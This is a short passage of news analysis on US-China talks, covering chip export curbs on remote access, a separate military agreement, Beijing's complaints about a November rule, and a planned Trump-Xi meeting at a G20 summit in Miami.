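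Chips came up in these months only as a trade dispute. Bessent said that curbs on remote access were now in place and that competition would not affect the military agreement, which suggests that Washington wants to keep the two subjects separate. Beijing links them, at least in public, since both its ministries complained that the November rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. Neither government's statements mention a cap on either country's chip production. Officials could have discussed one in private, but there is no sign of it.

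George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that both governments may want to start with a relatively easy issue, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts still to settle and the future of the truce still to decide.
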